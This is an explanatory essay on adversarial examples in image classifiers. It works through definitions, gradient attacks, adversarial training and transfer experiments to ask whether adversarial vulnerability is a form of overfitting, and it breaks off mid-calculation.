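# Adversarial Vulnerability and Overfitting in Machine Learning Models

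## What overfitting, variance and adversarial examples are

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "panda" to a photograph. Developers train it on labeled examples, then test it on examples it was not trained on. Overfitting, a long-standing problem, occurs when a classifier fits its training examples in ways that do not hold for new data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that the classifier mislabels it even though the correct label has not changed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a barely visible change that made the network mislabel it.

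A network that labels 95% of new photographs correctly, but fails on almost all of them after a change nobody can see, seems to have memorised its training examples without learning the concept. Early attempts to explain adversarial examples focused on overfitting and the nonlinearity of neural networks, according to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Whether adversarial vulnerability is a form of overfitting depends largely on what "overfitting" means, because researchers use the word for at least three different things.

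### Training error, test error and the gap between them

A training sample consists of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is an input, written as a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and each y is its label. If f is the trained classifier, then

training error = (number of training pairs with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n

Test error is the share of pairs a model gets wrong among new pairs from the same source as the training data. The train-test gap is test error minus training error. A network that gets 0% of its training images wrong and 5% of its test images wrong has a gap of 5 percentage points. Training and test errors are called "clean" when nobody has altered the inputs.

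Training uses a loss L(θ, x, y) instead of the error, because the number of mistakes changes in jumps as the parameters change. The loss is large when a network with parameters θ gives the correct label y a low score on input x. The training program computes the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

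### Three senses of overfitting

"Overfitting" most often means a large gap between training and test error. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) illustrate this by fitting a curve to 18 points on a smooth function, adjusting the weights in a sum of fixed functions. With 15 fixed functions, the curve misses some points slightly but follows the smooth function well. With 18, it passes through every point, so the training error is zero, but it swings wildly between the points and the error everywhere else is larger.

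Adding more building blocks improves the fit again. With 40, the curve passes through all 18 points and follows the true function more closely than the smaller fits do. This second fall in test error, past the size at which a model can first fit all its training data, is called double descent. Because of it, zero training error does not by itself imply a large test error.

None of the 18 points in that example was mislabelled, since they all lie exactly on the function. Models can also fit noisy data. Suppose that 3% of the photographs in a training set carry the wrong label. A model that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, interpolates the data, and its outputs for the mislabelled photographs are wrong. Fitting these labels sometimes greatly increases test error, but some interpolating models still have low clean test error, which researchers call benign overfitting.

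The word "overfitting" also describes a pattern within a single training run, in which training error keeps falling while test error falls at first and then rises. The usual remedy is early stopping, which means ending the run near the point of lowest test error. A gap between training and test error at one moment is not enough to show this kind of overfitting, because a network can have a gap of ten points and still improve on test data with every further pass through the training set.

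The three senses of overfitting require different evidence. Comparing training and test error on one finished model reveals a gap. Detecting fitted noise requires knowing which labels are wrong, and detecting rising test error requires a record of test error throughout training. A claim that a model "overfits" can therefore be true in one sense and false or untested in another.

### Bias and variance

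Variance often comes up in the same breath as overfitting, and it too has an exact meaning. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a different sample T from the same source. Write f(x; T) for the output at input x of the model trained on T, and f̄(x) for the average of those outputs over all samples. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, use the standard definitions for squared loss. At a given input they come to:

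variance = average over T of ‖f(x; T) − f̄(x)‖²

bias = ‖y − f̄(x)‖²

average over T of ‖y − f(x; T)‖² = bias + variance

Many textbooks call the middle quantity the squared bias. The last line comes from writing the error y − f(x; T) as the sum of y − f̄(x) and f̄(x) − f(x; T), squaring it, and averaging over T. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average themselves average to zero.

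For example, suppose the correct output is 1 and three retrained models give 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Their average is 0.7, so the squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.027. The average squared error is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.117, which is the sum of the squared bias and the variance.

High variance and a large train-test gap often occur together, since a model that fits the quirks of its training sample will change when the sample changes. They are still separate quantities, because the gap is a property of one trained model, while observing variance requires training at least two. Yu and colleagues estimate variance by training models on two disjoint halves of the training set, which leaves each model with half as much data.

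Variance is also easy to confuse with input sensitivity, which is how much the output of one fixed model changes when its input changes slightly. A model that ignores its input and always outputs the share of positive labels in its training sample has some variance, because retraining it on a new sample can shift its output, but no change to the input can affect it. A hand-written rule that answers "positive" if the pixel values add up to more than 100 has zero variance, because it involves no training, but a minute change can flip its answer for an image whose pixels add up to 100.01. An attacker exploits input sensitivity, and experiments are needed to determine whether variance has anything to do with it.

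### What counts as an adversarial example

Petersen and Zech define an adversarial example as an altered input x′ that lies within a set distance of the original x, has the same correct answer as x, and is misclassified by a classifier that is right on x. The last condition separates an adversarial example from an ordinary mistake, where the classifier already fails on the unaltered input.

The data cannot always determine the correct answer that the condition refers to. A camera would not produce a photograph of a panda with a faint layer of computed noise, so such an image may lie outside the source from which training and test data come. A person would still call it a panda. Petersen and Zech therefore assume a "ground-truth classifier" that represents human judgement and also covers such inputs.

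The distance limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and it has no meaning until one says how to measure distance. Two measures, or norms, are common. For a change δ with coordinates δ₁, δ₂ and so on,

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

A bound on the ℓ∞ norm limits how much any single pixel may change, but not how many pixels change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 784 pixels, here with brightness between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 has size 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 in the ℓ2 norm. Turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 in both. The first change is therefore smaller in the ℓ∞ norm but larger in the ℓ2 norm, so an error rate "at ε = 1" can't be interpreted unless the norm is given.

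The budget also has to be small enough that the correct label doesn't change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey. This fools every classifier, so we learn nothing about a particular classifier from its failure.

With norm and budget fixed, there are two risks to compare:

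clean risk = probability that f(x) ≠ y

attacked risk = probability that some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y

Clean error and attacked error are the same quantities measured on an actual set of inputs. A model is adversarially vulnerable, or susceptible, if its attacked error is much higher than its clean error on the same data.

### How a gradient attack works

Training changes a model's parameters to lower the loss on fixed inputs. An attacker can find adversarial examples with the same methods, by holding the parameters fixed and changing the input to raise the loss.

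Goodfellow and colleagues derived the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so that g₁ is the rate at which the loss rises with the first pixel. For a small change δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

Under an ℓ∞ budget each δⱼ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, independently of the others. The sum is therefore largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient:

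x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

With g = (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the change predicted to raise the loss most is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the predicted rise is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, this is exactly the worst change within the budget. For a deep network it is only an approximation, because the gradient changes along the way.

Projected gradient descent deals with that by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry and colleagues use, it runs as follows:

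1. Start at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
3. If a pixel has strayed further than ε from its original value, set it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat the last two steps a fixed number of times. A thorough attacker then starts again from other random points and keeps the worst result.

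On MNIST, the attack took 40 steps of size 0.01 and could change each pixel by at most ε = 0.3, so a pixel of brightness 0.5 could end up anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

Szegedy and colleagues had earlier searched for the smallest change to the input, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that makes the network output a chosen wrong label, without limiting the size of the change in advance.

Attacked error depends on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist attacks, then measured an attacked error of 4.4% with a single step, 6.8% with forty steps, and 10.7% with a hundred steps and twenty restarts. A measured attacked error is a lower bound on the true one, since a better search might have found more mistakes. Nobody can tell in general how loose the bound is. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that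 the final losses lay close together, without extreme outliers. They therefore conjecture that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better, but concede that isolated, much worse points could exist where such a search does not reach.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training inputs. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

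minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The training program draws a small batch of examples and runs projected gradient descent against the current network to alter each of them. It then updates the parameters using the altered inputs with their original labels. It repeats the attack for the next batch because the parameters have changed and the old alterations may no longer be the harmful ones. Danskin's theorem justifies the update by showing that a gradient descent step computed at the worst input lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's assumptions do not quite hold for neural networks, because their loss has kinks and the attack finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues observed a steady decrease in the attacked training loss.

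Worst-case changes to an input affect a model differently from random noise of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on a mixture of clean inputs and one-step adversarial examples with ε = 0.25, and its error under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same size instead, the error was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Random changes to some pixels raise the loss while changes to others lower it, so the effects mostly cancel.

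The 17.9% figure measures resistance only to a one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets, networks trained on one-step examples have no resistance to projected gradient descent. They say that such a network "overfits" to the one-step examples, which form a very restricted set. This use of the word fits none of the three senses above, because the gap in performance is between one attack and another, not between training data and test data.

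### Two ways to split the attacked error

Attacked error can be high for more than one reason, and two identities help to separate them. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, state the first:

attacked error = clean error + probability that x is classified correctly but a wrong answer lies within ε

The proof divides the inputs that count towards attacked error into two groups. The first contains every input the model already gets wrong, since the attacker may leave the input unchanged. The second contains every input the model gets right at x but wrong somewhere within the budget. No input belongs to both groups, so their probabilities add up to the attacked error. Zhang and colleagues call the last term the boundary error because it covers correctly classified inputs that lie close to the boundary where the model's answer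 changes.

The identity follows from the definitions alone, so it holds even when the budget is large enough to change the correct answer. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips perfectly has a clean error of 0% and an attacked error of 100%, because the budget always allows an input to be moved into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% for both. But moving the input also changes its correct label, so the perfect classifier has made no mistake that a person would recognise, and the altered inputs are not adversarial examples under the definition above. The boundary error equals the share of inputs that have an adversarial example only when the budget is small enough to leave the correct answer unchanged.

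The other identity follows from the definition of a gap, applied to attacked inputs:

attacked test error = attacked training error + attacked train-test gap

It shows how much of the failure on test data was already present on the training data. The figures below, invented for illustration, describe an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, each under a strong attack with a fixed budget.

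| Illustrative error rates | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, clean inputs | 0% | 5% |
| Ordinary network, attacked inputs | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained network, clean inputs | 3% | 15% |
| Adversarially trained network, attacked inputs | 10% | 50% |

Real measurements can look much like this. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with a clean test error of 0.8%, and a one-step attack with ε = 0.3 raised the error to 93.6%. They also adversarially trained a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its test error was 12.7% on clean images and 54.2% under attack.

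Comparing training data with test data shows overfitting in the sense of a gap, while comparing clean inputs with attacked ones shows vulnerability. The ordinary network has a clean gap of 5 points and an attacked gap of zero, but it misclassifies every attacked test input. The first identity splits this 100% attacked test error into 5% clean error and 95% boundary error, and the second splits it into 100% attacked training error and a gap of zero. The adversarially trained network is less vulnerable but has much larger gaps. Its attacked test error of 50% consists of 15% clean error and 35% boundary error by the first identity, or 10% attacked training error and a gap of 40 points by the second. This network would be a case of robust overfitting if its attacked test error had been lower earlier in the run and had risen while its attacked training error kept falling.

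### One failure or two

Someone who thinks that vulnerability is overfitting could answer the upper half of the table by pointing out that the attacked training images are not, strictly, training images. A network that classifies x correctly but misclassifies inputs very close to x has fitted only the training point itself, which sounds like a failure to generalise. Szegedy and colleagues note that people had taken this very local kind of generalisation for granted.

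"Overfitting" can be defined to include being wrong near a training point, but then every vulnerable model overfits by definition. Attributing vulnerability to overfitting would then explain nothing and give no predictions about generalization gaps, noisy labels or longer training. The explanation is informative only if overfitting can be measured without running the attack.

Whether adversarial vulnerability and overfitting are the same failure depends on what overfitting means. If it means a gap between training and test error on clean inputs, closing the gap should bring error on adversarial inputs down towards clean error. If it means fitting noise, correcting wrong labels should make a model harder to attack, even where its clean test error hardly changes. If it means test error that rises with further training, stopping earlier should make the model less vulnerable. If high variance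 causes the vulnerability, models trained on different samples should fail on different inputs, and an adversarial example made for one model should seldom fool another.

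## Early tests of the overfitting explanation

The argument for blaming overfitting is roughly that a deep network is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern in its training sample, including accidental ones. Its predictions between the training points depend partly on these accidental patterns, so some predictions are wrong, and an attacker searches for the inputs that produce them.

"Overfitting" means fitting the accidental patterns in one training sample, which normally produces a gap between clean training error and clean test error. If overfitting explains adversarial examples, they should be specific to one model and one sample, because another sample contains different accidental patterns. They should also be rare close to the training points, where the network was given the correct answer, and absent from models too simple to fit their own training data. The experiments of Szegedy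 and colleagues provide evidence on all three predictions.

### Attacks on the training images

Szegedy and colleagues trained six classifiers on MNIST and searched for the smallest change that would make each classifier mislabel each of its training images. They measured the size of a change as the root-mean-square change per pixel:

distortion = √( [(x′₁ − x₁)² + … + (x′ₙ − xₙ)²] / n ), where n = 784

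Distortion here is the ℓ2 norm divided by √784 = 28, so a distortion of 0.06 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.7. The last column below gives the average distortion that reduced accuracy on the training set to 0%. Weight decay penalizes large weights, which limits how closely a model can fit its data.

| Classifier | Clean training error | Clean test error | Distortion for 0% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
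| Linear, weak weight decay | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, stronger weight decay | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Classifier on top of an autoencoder | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The search had no fixed limit on distortion, so the 0% accuracy matters only because the changes were so small. Random noise with a distortion of 0.1, well above what the attack needed, left the training error of both two-layer networks at 0%. Noise of 0.3 raised it only to 5% and 4.3%. The networks therefore gave the right answer almost everywhere around each training image and failed only in particular directions, which means they had not memorised isolated points.

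Training images were also not noticeably safer than test images. In a further experiment, Szegedy and colleagues attacked test images on networks trained on half of the data and needed average distortions of 0.058 to 0.062. The comparison with the attacks on training images is rough because the networks differ, but it shows no sign of the protection near training points that the overfitting argument predicts.

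The linear classifier with extreme weight decay tests the prediction about simple models. It misclassifies more than a fifth of its training images and does slightly better on test images, so it has essentially no train-test gap. An attacker can still fool it on every image. The distortion has to be more than twice as large as for the two-layer networks, which gives some support to the weaker claim that overfitting makes attacks easier. Across the six models, a larger gap also tends to go with a smaller distortion. But the weakly regularised linear classifier is about as easy to fool as the two-layer networks, with less than half their gap. Among the linear models, weight decay changes both the gap and the weights that the attacker exploits, so we can't tell from these six results whether the gap itself matters.

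### Training on separate halves of the data

To test whether adversarial examples depend on the training sample, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same layer sizes, while B's were different. They then made adversarial examples for each network from test images and tested them on the other two. An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model it wasn't made for.

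Szegedy and colleagues used the adversarial examples with perturbations of two sizes. The smaller was the minimum that fooled the original network, about 0.06. For the larger, they scaled the same perturbation up to 0.1.

| Made for | Shown to | Error at about 0.06 | Error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (same half) | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A (same half) | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C (other half) | 5.9% | 43% |
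| B | C (other half) | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A (other half) | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B (other half) | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | A, B and C | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting" to a particular model or training set, which leaves open that overfitting is part of the cause. They concede that the examples' "effectiveness decreases considerably" on a network trained on other data. Minimal examples made for a network trained on one half of the data caused 5.1% to 8.2% error on a network trained on the other half, only a few points more than noise of the same size.

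The minimal examples probably understate how much the networks have in common. Each lies barely on the wrong side of the first network's decision boundary, so a second network with the same weakness and a slightly different boundary will still classify it correctly. The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) has a parameter that controls how strongly the first model must misclassify the example, and raising it produces examples that transfer to other models. Enlarging the changes to 0.1 has a similar effect. The error between networks trained on different halves of the data then rises to between 22% and 50%, which is 8 to 18 times the error from noise. Adversarial examples should not transfer this well if they are purely accidents of one sample of training data.

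The stretched examples also provide the best evidence for the overfitting explanation. Those made for A fooled B, which had different layer sizes but the same training images, 98% of the time. They fooled C, which had the same layer sizes as A but different training images, only 43% of the time. Examples made for B fooled A 96% of the time and C only 22%. A good part of what the attack found therefore depended on the training sample. The experiment used only three small networks and one split of the data, so the exact proportions shouldn't carry much weight. It refutes the claim that all adversarial examples are accidents of the training sample, but some of them may be.

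### Agreement on the wrong answer

Goodfellow and colleagues added that different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. They argued that if each model had overfitted in its own way, there would be no reason for their errors to match far from the training data.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (Goodfellow et al., 2014) took adversarial examples that fooled a deep network and tested them on two much simpler models: a softmax classifier, which is linear, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near certain learned points. The softmax classifier gave the deep network's wrong label 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. These figures are low partly because the simpler models often classified the examples correctly. When both models in a pair were wrong, the softmax classifier agreed with the deep network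 84.6% of the time, the RBF network agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time, and the RBF network agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time.

With ten classes there are nine wrong labels, so two models that chose among them evenly and independently would agree 11% of the time. The true baseline is probably higher, because mistakes are concentrated in a few classes. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed noise to an MNIST network, 45.3% of its confident answers were "5". Even so, a shared preference for certain digits does not easily explain 84.6% agreement.

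A more serious weakness is that the test compared different kinds of model but trained them all on the same sample. The models might therefore agree because they had fitted the same chance patterns in those images. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesise that all these models resemble one linear classifier, whose weights are about the same whichever subset of the data it is trained on, because learning algorithms generalise. If they are right, attackers exploit what a model has learned reliably. The agreement figures fit this hypothesis, but testing the claim about subsets requires an experiment that splits the training data, as Szegedy and colleagues' did.

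### Can overfitting be shared?

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, argue that researchers "falsely concluded" from the transfer of adversarial examples between models that overfitting had nothing to do with them, because they treated overfitting as a random effect. They maintain that models with more parameters than they need can all overfit in the same way when trained on the same dataset by the same procedure. A test set would not reveal this, because training and test images are usually very similar.

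MNIST digits sit on a uniform background. A network can rely on this without losing accuracy on the test set, which has the same background, and every other network trained on MNIST may come to rely on it too. Galloway and colleagues found something like this in two MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained independently of each other. In both networks, 29 of the 32 first-layer filters were approximately zero, and each of the other three had a single non-zero element, with similar values in the two networks. These layers did little more than rescale the pixels and cut off faint ones. Adding a constant to every pixel mostly changes the background colour, and people can still read the digits, but it reduced the accuracy of such networks more than that of undefended or well-regularised ones.

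Galloway and colleagues' reply is logically right. Szegedy and colleagues took both halves of their training data from MNIST, so the transfer of adversarial examples between models trained on each half shows that the vulnerability is not peculiar to one half, but not whether it is peculiar to MNIST. However, Galloway and colleagues have changed what "overfitting" means. They use it to mean learning regularities that hold throughout one dataset but fail outside it. This kind of overfitting produces no gap between training and test performance, involves no wrong labels, and does not make test error rise with further training. It is a real problem, but we can only detect it with data from another source. They also report that, among their linear models for telling 3s from 7s, the one with the highest clean test accuracy was the most vulnerable. This supports their view that clean accuracy is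 a poor guide to robustness, but it does not identify shared overfitting as the reason.

Excess parameters do not seem to be necessary for adversarial vulnerability either. The linear classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues fooled have 7,850 parameters (10 × 784 weights and 10 offsets) and were trained on 60,000 images. A shared training procedure also can't account for every case in which adversarial examples transfer between models. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* cites earlier work in which adversarial examples made for neural networks also fooled random forests, which combine many decision trees and learn in an entirely different way.

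### Later work on transfer

Later work found that adversarial examples transfer much less consistently than the early papers can suggest. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) measured how often examples made for one MNIST network fooled 100 other networks, and then 100 random forests, and described transfer as chaotic and unpredictable. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) drew on that work and warned that claims about transfer are often overstated, because nobody can reliably predict whether a given example will fool an unseen model.

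According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), changes made to fool an ordinarily trained model tend to work less well on other architectures. The exceptions were close relatives, such as a smaller and a larger version of the same design. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of the input different classifiers are sensitive to under attack. Ordinary classifiers had almost no similarity, and attacks transferred weakly between them. Adversarially trained classifiers were more alike, even across architectures, and a standard projected gradient attack on one transferred better to the others.

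These findings weaken the original argument against overfitting, which relied on transfer being widespread. They also lend some support to Galloway and colleagues. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that with one attack, transfer depended mostly on whether two detectors shared a backbone, the large network each was built on. With another attack, shared pretraining and training data mattered more. That is what we would expect if shared data causes shared weaknesses. But the study did not measure the detectors' gradients or internal representations, so the cause remains an interpretation.

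Weak transfer does not prove that a model has overfitted, because an adversarial example can overfit the model used to make it even if that model has not overfitted its own training data. A different attack on the same two models might transfer well. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) notes that earlier work attributed weak transfer to examples overfitting their source model. In this account, the attacker's search corresponds to training, the source model corresponds to the training data, and the "transferability gap" is the difference between the attack's success on the source model and its success on the target.

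Proposed explanations for transfer now include similar decision boundaries, overlapping regions of adversarial examples and the simplicity of the source model. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes conflicting results for at least one other candidate, the flatness of the loss around an example. Some authors still consider the overfitting question settled. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, cites transfer as a sign of a systematic weakness and says that adversarial examples are not merely a by-product of overfitting, but does not test this claim. Transfer alone can't settle the question, because it varies with the pair of models and the attack.

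### Networks that have never been trained

Testing untrained networks separates vulnerability from overfitting more cleanly. Their weights are random, so they haven't been fitted to any sample and cannot overfit in any sense, including Galloway and colleagues'.

A linear function shows why such a network can still be easy to attack. Take

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

and let the sign of f(x) decide between two classes. Draw each weight at random with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and take an input of length ‖x‖ = √d. The variance of f(x) is then ‖x‖²/d = 1, so the output is typically around 1 or −1. The gradient of f with respect to the input is the list of weights itself, whose length is also close to 1. Moving the input a distance t against the gradient therefore lowers the output by about t, and a move of length around 1 is typically enough to change its sign. Compared with the input's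 own length, this is a change of about 1/√d. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image it comes to under 4%, and it shrinks as the number of pixels grows.

Daniely and Schacham extended this to deep networks in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They considered networks with random weights and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, and assumed that each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed non-zero input x of dimension d, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, reverses the network's answer with probability approaching 1 as the dimensions grow. So most inputs from any source have a nearby point that the network classifies differently. Since the theorem applies even where some other classifier would be robust, the weakness comes from the network rather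 than the task.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) covers networks with one hidden layer that can be much wider than the input. For smooth units, the core of the proof is that the gradient changes by only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, for each unit of distance. The network is therefore almost linear over the short distance an attacker needs, and the calculation above applies with little change. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves a similar result for any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths. It also shows that if the number of layers grows fast enough with the size of the input, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, so an attacker can barely change it.

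Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks, the kind usually used for images. They proved that, with probability at least 95%, a single gradient step of about the same relative size reverses the output. The proof requires smooth units, a fixed number of layers, and widths that do not grow too much from layer to layer.

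These theorems show that networks can be extremely sensitive to small input changes without overfitting. However, their "adversarial examples" differ from the usual ones because they reverse an untrained network's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. On a balanced two-class task, such a network has a clean error of about 50% and an attacked error close to 100%. A trained network starts from a clean error of perhaps 1%, and the theorems do not establish how sensitive it remains after training.

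Results on untrained networks also don't rule out variance as a cause of vulnerability, because an untrained network has no training sample to vary. The nearest equivalent is to redraw the random weights. Bubeck and colleagues show that a wide network's output at a fixed input is then approximately normally distributed around zero, so the average over many draws carries no information and the whole output is variation between draws. Someone who blames vulnerability on instability between models could point out that these vulnerable networks are as unstable as they could be.

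BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how this instability changes when training begins. He trained two networks with independent random weights to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, and computed the angle between their adversarial directions, averaged over at least 100 test images. Before training, the directions were nearly perpendicular, as random directions in 3,072 dimensions almost always are, so a change that fools one untrained network has very little effect on the other. After one training step, in which each network saw a different batch of 128 images, the average angle had dropped below 40°, although both networks were still at 50% accuracy.

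Two networks can come to share adversarial directions before they have learned anything measurable about cats or dogs. This is hard to reconcile with Goodfellow and colleagues' view that transfer comes from what models reliably learn. It is at least as hard to reconcile with the idea that the networks share an overfitted solution, since neither had yet fitted its data. BenShmuel's explanation is that the first update pushes the weights of both networks in similar directions. The effect looks larger than it might otherwise, partly because he counted opposite directions as aligned, although an opposite change need not fool the second network. He also used the Adam optimiser, whose early steps are large, and the effect was smaller with plain gradient descent.

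Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and are vulnerable for the same reason as random ones. A small experiment by Daniely and Schacham suggests that the distances to adversarial examples, at least, are similar. They trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to distinguish even MNIST digits from odd ones, after rescaling every image to length 28. At that scale, the theory for random networks predicts adversarial examples at a distance of around 1. Daniely and Schacham attacked 1,000 images and found an adversarial example within a few units of most of them.

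## How a model with no overfitting can still be attacked

Untrained networks are sensitive to small changes without having fitted anything, but they get about half of their ordinary inputs wrong. A better test is a model that is accurate on new data, has no train-test gap, has fitted no noise and would come out the same if retrained. If an attacker can still fool that model, adversarial vulnerability requires neither variance nor overfitting in any of its three senses. Linear classifiers provide such a case and are simple enough to work out by hand.

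### Many small changes add up

A linear classifier answers according to the sign of a weighted sum:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the fast gradient sign method moves each coordinate by the full ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by

ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + … + ε|wₙ| = ε‖w‖₁

If an attacker shifts each of a linear model's n inputs by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues based their linear explanation of adversarial examples on this effect, which grows in proportion to n although no input changes by more than ε. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are equal in size, they typically move the score by only εm√n. On an image of 784 pixels, the attack therefore moves the score about 28 times as far as noise does.

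Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. The model misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images attacked with ε = 0.25. People can still read the altered digits, because MNIST pixels are close to either black or white. Like the linear classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues attacked, the model has far fewer parameters than training images, and its problem is closer to too little flexibility than too much. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear model cannot stay constant around each training point and also give different answers at different points, whereas a deep network could in principle do both.

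An input with label y = +1 or −1 is still classified correctly after the attack only if y · score(x) is greater than ε‖w‖₁. Both quantities can grow with the number of coordinates n, so a large n does not guarantee that the attack succeeds. The attack succeeds when each coordinate provides less evidence about the label than a change of ε can remove.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that the linear theory doesn't easily explain why many-step attacks beat one-step attacks on deep networks. If the networks were linear, one step would already be the best attack. This is a good reason to doubt that linearity fully explains why deep networks are vulnerable, but it doesn't affect the result for linear models.

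### The best possible classifier can be easy to fool

A real logistic regression still learns from a finite sample, so someone could suspect a little overfitting even there. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, avoid this problem with an artificial task whose probabilities are all given in advance. With 10,000 weak features, it looks like this:

- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
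- One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise.
- Each of the 10,000 weak features follows a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1, independently of the others.

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. The sum S of the weak features has mean 300y and standard deviation √10,000 = 100, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

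The best classifier for clean data picks whichever label makes the observed input more probable. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, the strong feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944 times x₁, and each weak feature contributes 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 times its value. The rule is therefore

answer = sign(2.944·x₁ + 0.06·S)

To find its accuracy, we can assume y = +1, since the other case is symmetric. The strong feature has the same effect as 2.944/0.06 = 49.1 units of S.

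- In 95% of cases x₁ = +1, and the answer is right if S > −49.1. That threshold lies 3.49 standard deviations below the mean of 300, so the probability is 99.976%.
- In 5% of cases x₁ = −1, and the answer is right if S > 49.1. That threshold lies 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability is 99.395%.

clean accuracy = 0.95 × 99.976% + 0.05 × 99.395% = 99.95%

If an attacker lowers every weak feature by 0.06, which is small compared with each feature's noise, S falls by 10,000 × 0.06 = 600, so its mean moves from 300 to −300. The thresholds don't change, so they now lie 2.51 and 3.49 standard deviations above the mean.

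accuracy under attack = 0.95 × 0.605% + 0.05 × 0.024% = 0.58%

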